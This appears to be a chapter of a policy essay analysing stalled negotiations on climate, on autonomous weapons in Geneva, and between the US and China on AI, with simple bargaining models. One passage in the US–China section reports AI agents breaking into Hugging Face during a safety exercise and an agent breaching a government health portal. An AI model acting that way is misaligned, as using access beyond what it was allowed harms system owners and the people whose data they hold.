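Many economists would say that *free-riding* is enough to explain slow progress on climate change, so there is no need to study what each side believes. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with the world. It would therefore like others to cut while it does not, and this can be true even when every country understands the situation correctly and knows that the others do too.

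In a simple model, ten similar countries can each make a cut that costs the country 50 and brings all ten a benefit of 20 each. If all ten cut, each gains 150, but a country that acts alone loses 30. Suppose some of them sign a treaty and cut only if the members as a group gain from it. Two members would each get 40 for a cost of 50, so they do nothing. Three members each gain 10, and none of them wants to leave, because the other two would then stop cutting. A fourth country gains 60 by staying out and only 30 by joining, so the treaty stays at three members. *Bargaining in Climate Change Negotiations* (2018) describes this as the usual prediction of game theorists, who expect "only a handful of countries" to commit themselves, and to modest targets.

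Free-riding explains some of the record very well. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, which let each choose its own target, and the targets fell short. Optimism about bargaining does not predict that governments will sign a treaty and then do too little. The negotiators' median estimate of an 8% chance of staying below 2°C suggests that they did not expect governments to do enough.

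Free-riding explains less well why governments refused terms they later accepted. A free-rider welcomes weak rules, but at The Hague the EU, which wanted stricter ones, rejected the compromise. Eight months later it accepted similar credits for other countries. In Copenhagen, the conference refused to adopt an accord that it took over almost unchanged a year later. In both cases the costs and benefits of cutting emissions had barely changed, but what governments could hope to get from each other had.

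Permit prices dropped after the Copenhagen talks failed, which suggests that the failure surprised traders. It should have surprised nobody if everyone understood the incentive to free-ride. The drop also counts against models of open optimism, in which both sides foresee the delay. It fits better with people misjudging what others would accept, although one price movement among traders is weak evidence.

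The Baku talks are harder to classify. Rich countries that expected the United States to stop paying had a reason to offer less, because each would have to pay a larger share, but they raised their offer by $50 billion. Developing countries settled for far less than they had asked for after their prospects worsened. Both moves look like bargaining over shares. But free-riding may still have done a lot to keep the final figure low, since each donor would have liked the others to pay.

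Free-riding is probably the main reason countries cut their emissions so slowly, and mistaken expectations can at most explain why some agreements came a year or two late. Free-riding could matter less, and mistaken expectations more, in a treaty between two AI powers. If a cut costs the country making it 50 and benefits each country by 30, both gain 10 when both cut. Neither can then gain by leaving the treaty if the other would stop too, because there is no third country to keep cutting. This deterrent works only if each country can quickly see that the other has stopped.

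## Autonomous weapons talks in Geneva, 2014 to 2026

Like the climate conferences, the talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva work by consensus. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms causing excessive suffering or striking indiscriminately. Its rules for particular weapons are in five separate protocols, including a 1995 ban on blinding lasers, but the members have adopted no new ones since 2003.

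Under the consensus rule, any one member can block a proposal. Supporters of a treaty must therefore find wording that the most reluctant government will accept. Winning more supporters does not change what that government wants, though it would bring a treaty closer if members decided by vote. Human Rights Watch (2025) accused India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting the consensus rule. Defenders of the rule can reply that limits on a weapon achieve little if the countries building it do not join.

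### From expert meetings to draft elements

The members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Many governments and campaigners hoped the December 2021 review conference would open treaty negotiations. The members agreed only to keep talking, according to Al Arabiya English's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). Amnesty International UK blamed Russia and the United States in particular.

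In 2023 the members asked the experts to work by consensus on the elements of an "instrument" (UN, *Final report*, 2025). The members did not decide whether it would be a binding treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could draft together.

Working on this basis, the experts had a provisional description of the weapons by December 2025, though the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) warned that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept the hardest question, what to do next, out of the discussion. A UN transcript from 2026 records him telling the group that he would leave it to the review conference that November.

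On September 4, 2026, the last day of the group's work, three diplomats told Reuters' Olivia Le Poidevin that American and Russian opposition had put the text in doubt. The group still adopted its report by consensus that day. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the report describes the weapons, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch also complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened it. The objectors had accepted some content for an instrument but had not agreed to make it legally binding.

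### Rival plans for the review conference

Review conferences take place every five years. The UN and the Red Cross said the one in November 2026 offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). By the time it opened, governments had at least three plans to choose from.

| Plan | What the experts would produce | Timetable | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
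| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A draft protocol | 25 days of talks in 2027 | Binding |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee | A draft protocol | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | Binding |
| United States | Guidelines | Five years | None |
| Adopted on November 21 | "An instrument" | 2027 and 2028 | Experts to recommend in 2028 |

Magnus Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) gives the details of the seven-state plan, and his *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) gives those of the Peruvian plan. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) describes the American plan. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but he followed the talks more closely than most reporters.

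Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different things. In September, 76 states wanted to open negotiations, including 70 members of the Convention, about 55% of its membership. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On October 29, 163 states voted for a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. But that resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", so a government that wanted only guidelines could also vote for it. The 98 is therefore the better measure of support for a treaty, even though it comes from campaigners.

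### The last night

The conference began with a dispute over procedure. The day before, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to observers such as the European Union speaking. Russia did object, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) described the disruption on the first day. Procedural disagreements also prevented the members from formally reviewing how well they were following the Convention's existing rules.

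By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed alternatives to most of the important words in the Peruvian plan. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then changed.

| Time | Proposed task for the experts |
|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; then an instrument with some binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without that presumption |
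| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected at 2:00 to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and the final text contained neither. The session ended just before 5:00, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes a report in the Guardian.

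Accounts differ on how much the United States was to blame. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says that activists accused both the United States and Russia but complained mainly about Russia's conduct that week. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) relays a Swissinfo report that names the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules. The evidence that Russia held out on the last night is stronger than the evidence that the United States did, but American diplomats may not have needed to say much because Russia was refusing anyway.

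### Whether the objectors were waiting for better terms

Russia may have held out that night because it wanted no treaty, or because it was willing to accept one but expected the majority to concede more first. By 2:00 the text no longer promised a binding treaty, and Russia still refused it, as a government opposed to any treaty would. But the majority then removed the words Russia disliked, so a government holding out for better terms would also have been right to refuse.

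The longer record suggests that the main objectors did not want a treaty. At the experts' closing session in September, Turkey's delegate restated its "consistent position" that the group's work should not be a step toward a legally binding instrument, according to a UN transcript. Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient, The Irish Times (2026) reported. That argument applies to any treaty, whereas a government waiting for better terms would probably say what they were.

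American policy has also been fairly steady. The United States promoted guidelines instead of a ban under Joe Biden in 2023 (Breaking Defense, 2023) and again under Donald Trump in 2026. Its vote in the General Assembly changed, though. In December 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed a resolution on autonomous weapons, but in October 2026 the United States and Israel joined them in voting no. The later resolution called for negotiations, so the two votes are not fully comparable, but the American position seems to have hardened.

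The preference for no treaty may depend on optimism about the arms race. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that Trump's 2025 security strategy promised American dominance in autonomous weapons. A government that expects to dominate has little to gain from limits. Yildiz's proof that optimists agree early does not cover optimism about doing well without a treaty. Losing ground in the race might change such a government's mind. However, Ukraine already uses AI-assisted drones against Russian forces, and this has not made Russia noticeably more willing to accept rules.

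Domestic constraints are another possible explanation. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations. If this was true, no concession made that night could have won his agreement, and he would have been in the position of Abreu and Gul's stubborn party. But the seven-state plan had been public for a month, so Moscow had time to send instructions. The claim is also useful in bargaining because other delegations cannot easily check it.

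Some governments may want limits but fear that their enemies would ignore them. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, called the choice over military AI a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. The disputes in Geneva that Løvold described, however, were about legal force and whether to create new rules. If fear of cheating had been the main obstacle, the delegates would probably have spent much of the week on inspection. Weak verification therefore looks like a secondary cause, although a government that thinks nobody could inspect a weapon's software might see no point in raising inspection.

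### Why supporters stayed in Geneva

Supporters of a treaty had plenty of warning. Løvold wrote in mid-October that the United States and Russia would probably push for voluntary measures, a veto over later steps and an extension without a firm deadline. The seven governments behind the most ambitious plan almost certainly knew at least as much as he did. Perhaps they asked for a treaty within a year so that a two-year timetable would look like a compromise.

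Staying in the talks does not show that they expected the objectors to soften. Suppose a treaty that includes the United States and Russia is worth 100 to the supporters, and a treaty without them is worth 30. The supporters can leave now and make the smaller treaty, or try for two more years in Geneva and make it then if they fail. If each year's delay costs a tenth of the value, trying again is worthwhile when the chance of success is p and

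0.81 × [100p + 30(1 − p)] > 30,

which holds if p is above about 10%. A supporter who thinks the objectors will very probably refuse again in 2028 may therefore still prefer to wait.

The case for staying is weaker if the objectors would sign only a diluted treaty. If that treaty were worth 50 instead of 100, the chance of success would have to exceed 35%. The case is also weaker if the weapons are spreading fast. In den Bosch warned in March that "if we wait then it almost gets to a stage where you're too late" (Reuters, 2026). If a two-year delay reduced the value of either treaty by 40% instead of 19%, supporters would need a 29% chance of getting the full treaty.

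Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have an alternative in the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, so no country has a veto. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and within a week the General Assembly adopted the same text by a large majority. Supporters have already raised autonomous weapons there. In 2023, 164 states backed a resolution on the risks of the weapons, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Nations meet at UN for 'killer robot' talks as regulation lags* (2025). The 2024 resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to talks in New York in May 2025.

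So far, however, supporters have mostly used the General Assembly to put pressure on the Geneva talks. The October 2026 resolution asked the Convention's members to negotiate and did not start separate negotiations in New York. Supporters have also talked about leaving Geneva before. After the failure in 2021, campaigners said a separate process might be necessary, and Fortune (2021) reported a view that the failure might be the best opportunity in years. The same governments were still in Geneva five years later, which gave objectors reason to doubt that they would leave in 2026.

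A treaty among willing countries also has precedents. Countries frustrated with the Convention's slow progress on landmines negotiated a ban outside the UN process and signed it in 1997. The United States never joined, but WGCU notes that over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles. A ban may therefore influence countries that refuse to sign it. The example is less encouraging now because several countries have recently withdrawn from the ban, as Swissinfo pointed out. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same problem if its members came to fear a war with a country outside it.

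Each side seems to have understood the other's aims well. The majority knew that Russia opposed a treaty, but the sequence of drafts suggests that it did not know how weak a text Russia would require. Giving up a few words at a time is a sensible way to find an opponent's limit, but it also gives the opponent reason to think more concessions may follow. The objectors appear to have judged better what the majority would accept, though they may have been guessing too. No private Russian or American papers from that week are public.

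### An agreement to decide later

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted governments to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu said the way to one was "still open; it's not closed", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, was also pleased that members would begin work on an international instrument after more than ten years of discussion.

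Supporters of a treaty were mostly disappointed. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol, and afterward it called the adopted mandate "watered-down". The governments accepted it anyway, presumably because they thought a weak mandate was better than none.

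The objectors' opinion of the result is harder to establish, because the Los Angeles Times and Anews quoted no Russian or American official on it. Løvold thought the two powers "got what they had sought", which is right about the veto but otherwise overstated. The American plan would have ruled out binding rules and allowed five years for drafting, while the adopted mandate allows two years and lets the experts recommend a binding protocol. The objectors may have accepted this to keep the majority in a forum where they have a veto instead of driving it to the General Assembly. Turkey, for one, had said in September that it preferred to continue under the Convention "on the basis of consensus".

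The members agreed to change the experts' task. Under the 2023 mandate the experts worked on elements of an instrument, and they now have to prepare the instrument and recommend its legal form. But the members postponed deciding whether the rules should bind them, a question that had divided them since at least 2021. The late hour of the agreement is weak evidence of the kind of deadline effect that optimism produces, because the conference could finish on time only by leaving that question out.

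Postponement makes sense for supporters of binding rules if something is likely to change by 2028. A new American government might not be such a change, since the United States also opposed binding rules under Biden. The next president will also take office in January 2029, after the experts are due to make their recommendation.

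## US–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China can reach an agreement on AI without other governments' consent, whereas any of 128 governments can block a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Yet between November 2023 and November 2026, the two countries put very little in writing. They agreed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that officials would meet to discuss AI, and that they would set up a channel to warn each other about incidents.

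### The first round and the two-year gap

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to begin government talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023. The first round took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and achieved little. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI," with the American side bringing technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks and the Chinese side bringing foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips.

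If Singer is right, each government had misjudged what the other wanted to discuss before any bargaining began, but not how confident the other was of winning the race. American officials had good reason to expect China to raise the chip controls, because it had objected to them ever since the United States introduced them in October 2022. They may have hoped to talk about risks anyway.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this affirmation. It was easy to agree on because neither had announced a plan to give that decision to a machine and neither had to let the other inspect anything.

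The planned second round never reached the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, called the result a two-year freeze. The change of government explains most of this gap more simply than each side's optimism that the other would concede, but it doesn't explain why there was no second round in the eight months between the Geneva talks and the inauguration. Either side could have been waiting for the American election, but no public document shows that one was.

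The United States and China have also taken part in the international AI summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Both signed the Bletchley declaration, which recognized that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. China took part in the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the summit statement, but the United States refused to. Both signed the declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, but it contained no concrete commitments. Signing such texts has almost no consequences for a government, so the signatures are poor evidence of what either country expects from the AI race.

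### Three summits in 2026

A new AI model helped restart the talks. In the spring of 2026 the American company Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, which could find software flaws that human experts had missed for decades. White House officials said that such models made a "channel of communication" with China essential, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. China proposed formal talks led by Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, although neither ministry specializes in AI.

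Mythos also changed minds in Beijing. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials at first suspected American hype, or a pretext for denying China access. They then began to worry that American firms would have powerful hacking tools while Chinese networks stayed exposed. A government that is waiting to persuade its rival hopes for evidence like this. But Lee describes a change in what Chinese officials thought about the danger, not in who they thought would win.

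Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. On May 19 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced the talks by then, but Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed them in interviews, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Bessent said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks. By July they were planned for September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which cites Reuters.

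That visit produced the first matching US and Chinese statements on AI since Trump's return. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which include a dialogue about risks and benefits, a channel for incidents and another exchange by November. The White House added that both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government kept "AI" in its text, and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The White House had thus reported an agreement that the Chinese government did not confirm, which is a reason to be cautious about what American officials said two months later, even though the name itself matters little.

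Trump and Xi met again for an hour on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific economic summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. In the Chinese account, which Global Times took from Xinhua (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but he did not mention armed forces.

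| Meeting | What both governments published | What one side alone reported |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | | China announced government talks; American officials confirmed them in interviews |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | The White House said that both sides would use the term "super intelligence" |
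| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing on military decisions | Bessent described an agreement on humans in military decisions; Trump announced "joint guardrails" |

Perhaps Bessent made a general remark by Xi sound more specific than it was, or Xi said more in private than his government wanted to publish. Even if Bessent's account is exact, the agreement leaves open whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at once, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". Nobody announced what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

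Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in Miami on December 14 and 15, as Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reported in early December. The truce in their trade war expires on January 10. Shortly before the report, the American government warned companies that they could lose their assets under new Chinese regulations if they complied with American export controls. China accused the American government of double standards.

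### Why a channel for incidents was easier to agree on

In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. If agents like these entered a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might take it for an American attack. A quick way to explain such an accident would help both governments, whichever was ahead in the AI race. The limited test ban treaty of 1963 had a similar advantage, since neither side had to guess how many inspections the other would accept.

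The two governments have not yet worked out how the channel would function. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need laws or rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A government that reports a runaway model also reveals something about what its models can do, and Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

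### What each government says about the race

American officials say the United States is ahead in AI. In May Bessent said the country could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". He called the Chinese "substantially behind us", though he also said they had "a very advanced AI industry". In September Trump put the lead at a year to a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On November 20 he ranked the United States first and China second and added, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

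When Bessent said the same day that China is "probably many years behind", he was talking about chips. He was explaining why Chinese companies had ordered so few of Nvidia's H200, the best AI chip they are allowed to buy, while they tried to build their own chip industry. A country can be years behind in making chips and only months behind in AI models, because its companies can stockpile chips, rent them abroad or use them more efficiently. The White House has also accused Chinese companies of *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers.

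Chinese officials make fewer claims about who is ahead. The foreign ministry calls China and the United States "two leading AI powers" and does not rank them. Researchers at Fudan University were more specific, writing that China leads in patents, publications, robotics and energy infrastructure, that the gap between the best models is narrowing, and that Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025. They also acknowledged that private investment in AI is about 23 times higher in the United States. That admission makes their account more believable, but they are research assistants and do not speak for the government.

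### How far behind Chinese models are

For the gap between models, the Fudan researchers relied on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. As of March, it put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a website that shows people two anonymous answers and asks which is better. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to those in chess. A model rated d points above another should win this share of their comparisons:

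1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The best models had ratings of around 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The percentage means little by itself, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce it to 1.6% without changing any votes.

Other estimates measure the gap in time. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind". He runs Google DeepMind, a competing laboratory, so his view is informed but not independent. The same month, the research group Epoch AI used an index combining many tests to estimate that Chinese models had been about seven months behind on average since 2023.

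These figures do not contradict each other. Arena records which answers people prefer, and a model can do well there while being much weaker at finding software flaws or doing research. Trump's estimate of a year or more is the longest of the three, but he may have been counting unreleased American models, or exaggerating. American officials also talk about the strongest models and the chips needed to train them, while Chinese researchers talk about how fast the gap is closing and how widely companies use AI. Each side can therefore conclude from the evidence it considers most important that it is doing well, as A and B did in the first section.

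Neither government can infer from a gap of some months who will lead when the main bargaining takes place. Suppose the American government puts its chance of still leading in two years at 80%, and the Chinese government puts its chance of overtaking by then at 50%. If the leader will take the whole surplus, set at 1, and the discount factor is 0.9 a year, the American side wants 0.65 today and the Chinese side wants 0.41, which together come to slightly more than the surplus. If the Chinese government's estimate were 40% instead, the two demands would add up to 0.97 and an agreement would be possible. China can therefore know that it is behind and still be hopeful enough to refuse, which in this example only requires it to put its chance above about 43%.

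### Chip controls as leverage

The two governments also disagree about what the export controls will do. American officials argue that advanced chips are essential for the strongest models and that the controls therefore keep China behind. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country that could copy it and "leapfrog" the United States. Chinese researchers reply that the controls push China to build its own supply chain. According to a Brookings Institution report cited in the Fudan article, the controls are likely to cause a shortage in the short term and faster Chinese development later.

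If both effects are real, each government has a reason to think that time favors it. They could both be right, the United States about the next two years and China about the next ten. Whether this prevents an agreement depends on when each expects the important bargaining to happen.

But opinions do not divide neatly by country. On November 20, Trump said of chip sales to China that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", which is close to the Chinese argument. Howard Lutnick, his commerce secretary, has favored selling American chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish. But four days before Trump's remark, Lutnick's department tightened the rules on China's access to chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

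The dispute over the H200 gives better evidence of what the Chinese government believes, because its choice required a significant sacrifice. By May the American government had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, each allowed to buy up to 75,000 of the chips. Chinese AI companies wanted them, but Lee writes that Beijing had slowed earlier purchases while officials argued over whether the chips would make China more dependent on the United States. Bessent said there were still few orders by late November.

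China could refuse to buy the chips without being very confident that its own chipmakers will succeed. Suppose that buying the chips would be worth 10 to China, but would take business from Chinese chipmakers, a loss of 20 to the country if they would otherwise have succeeded. If nothing else mattered, refusing would make sense only if Chinese officials thought success more likely than not. But they may also fear that the United States will cut off the supply again. If that fear reduces the value of buying to 5, they would refuse even if they gave their chipmakers only a 26% chance. The American conditions may also put them off, because the American government takes part of the revenue and the chips have to pass through the United States for testing, which makes Chinese officials worry about tampering.

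The United States could in principle relax its chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on safety. Singer says that the American side rejected this exchange in 2024 and should do so again. The exchange is difficult because American officials would be giving up controls that they think protect their lead and that make them confident. They would also be making concessions for some measures that China may adopt anyway, since it has begun to invest more in AI safety for its own reasons. If the Chinese government expects its own chipmakers to catch up, it would concede less each year in return for American chips.

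Chip restrictions have not stopped the talks. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule of November 16, but Xi met Trump three days later and the AI talks did not break off. This suggests that linkage to the chip dispute was not holding them up, though the trade truce probably gave both sides a reason to keep meeting.

### What each side thinks the other expects

The first of the three questions about beliefs, what each side expects, has at least a public answer. The second is harder.

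| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who it says is ahead | The United States, by a year or more | No official ranking; researchers describe a narrowing gap |
| What people there say about the other side's view | Bessent: China wants guardrails because America leads. Chris McGuire: China believes it can catch up | Fudan researchers: America now accepts China as a peer. Cui Fan: America wants to share the risks and keep its advantage |
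| What its leaders privately expect | No public record | No public record |

Bessent said in May that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead. Lee's account partly supports him, since Chinese officials worried about hacking tools that only American companies had. But that worry doesn't mean China expects to lose. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation on AI harder (VOA).

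Which of these opinions American leaders share affects whether the models of open optimism apply. If they agree with McGuire, both sides are hopeful and the Americans know it, as those models assume. If they agree with Bessent, they may expect China to accept American terms soon, and they will be waiting for a concession that the Chinese government does not intend to make.

Bessent's other statements suggest he did expect China to follow. He said the United States would put American "best practices" and "values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world". According to aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong, deputy director of a research center at Fudan, wrote in the same week that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defined alone. She is not an official either, but American officials could easily have read her article.

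Some Chinese observers may have misread the Americans too. The Fudan researchers took Bessent's phrase "the two AI superpowers" as the first public admission that China was a competitor on an equal footing, but Bessent called the Chinese "substantially behind" at about the same time. Officials in Beijing who shared that reading would expect more American concessions than Bessent had in mind. In November Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, read the American position more accurately. He thought the United States wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent said much the same on television, where he argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead.

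Both governments gain from sounding confident, so none of this shows what either privately believes. American officials can make the controls look successful by saying that China is many years behind, while Chinese officials can make them look pointless, and weaken the American case for keeping them, by saying that domestic chips are improving quickly. Even Trump's admission that China will make its own chips helped him justify his approval of H200 sales. American companies have interests too. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, warned in May that loopholes in the controls could help those laboratories close the gap to a few months.

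Public claims are still of some use because they show what a government has told its own voters, and the government will find it harder to sign a treaty that implies the opposite. Contradictions between officials also suggest that the American side has no single expectation for the Chinese side to discover. Historians would need something like an American intelligence assessment of what Xi expects from the race, written before the Shenzhen meeting, and its Chinese counterpart to answer the second question properly.

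### Whether the talks are deadlocked at all

Perhaps neither government wants limits on AI. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence (VOA). China also has an incentive to avoid limits, because it sees AI agents as a chance to leapfrog its rivals. However, neither side has publicly offered the other a limit on training or the power of models, so there is no public case of either rejecting a generous proposal.

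Trump's reasons also suggest that his dislike of limits depends partly on optimism. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He hoped the United States would do well without an agreement, which resembles the American hope of dominance in autonomous weapons. Two months later he announced joint guardrails while still claiming that the United States was ahead. By then midterm voters had shown that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres, and a series of technology failures had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. If the announcement was serious, pressure at home seems to have moved him more than any change in his view of who was winning.

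Trump's belief in an American lead may have helped the talks begin. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought it gave the president "more leeway" to approve discussions with China, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The same confidence can also make a president less willing to accept limits.

The difficulty of verifying an agreement may be another obstacle. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement on military decisions. It is almost impossible for an outsider to tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved what the software recommended. This difficulty could explain why the two sides chose subjects that need no inspection, such as testing methods and warnings about accidents. But it can't explain why they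 left the Shenzhen agreement out of their written statements, because in Lima they had published an equally unverifiable promise about nuclear weapons.

The third possibility is that the two governments wanted modest results and got them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the exchange should not be a trade of concessions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a broad framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommended narrow subjects such as safety tests and communication about incidents. McGuire thought that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, and Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. On this view, the talks went fairly well in 2026. The presidents agreed in May to hold them, and four months later both governments published matching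 texts.

This last explanation fits the events of 2026 best, since the two sides agreed on nearly everything they are known to have discussed, but it does not explain why their goals were so modest. McGuire attributed this to China's belief that it can catch up, and Trump gave the American lead as a reason to avoid guardrails. Optimism may therefore have kept limits off the agenda rather than causing a deadlock over them.

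The incident channel should show how much the two governments can settle when the AI race is not directly at stake. For it to work, they must agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call, which they can do even if they disagree about who will win the race. If they fail, the cause is more likely to be secrecy or lack of interest than optimism about winning.

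## Agreement terms that rely less on shared beliefs

Limits on training AI systems are harder to agree on than a channel for incidents, because they affect the race itself. But negotiators may be able to write terms that two governments would sign even though each expects to lead.

### Letting a later event decide the shares

Suppose A and B are each 75% sure of leading in the next period, and the leader will then take the whole surplus of 1. With δ at 0.9, waiting is worth 0.675 to each, so no fixed division today can satisfy both. But they could start cooperating now under a treaty that gives the whole surplus to whoever leads in the next period. Each values that treaty at 0.75, so both prefer to sign. Such a term is called a *contingent clause* because what it provides depends on a later event that both sides can observe.

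Under the clause, each side takes the same gamble as it would by waiting, but without losing a tenth of the surplus to delay. A side that puts its chance of leading at p values the clause at p and waiting at 0.9p, so it prefers the clause to waiting whatever the other side thinks. A mistaken belief about what the other side believes can still prevent agreement. Suppose A puts its own chance at 75% and thinks that B puts its own at only 20%. A then expects B to settle for 0.18 today. A would rather offer that and keep 0.82 than accept a clause worth 0.75, but a confident B will refuse the offer.

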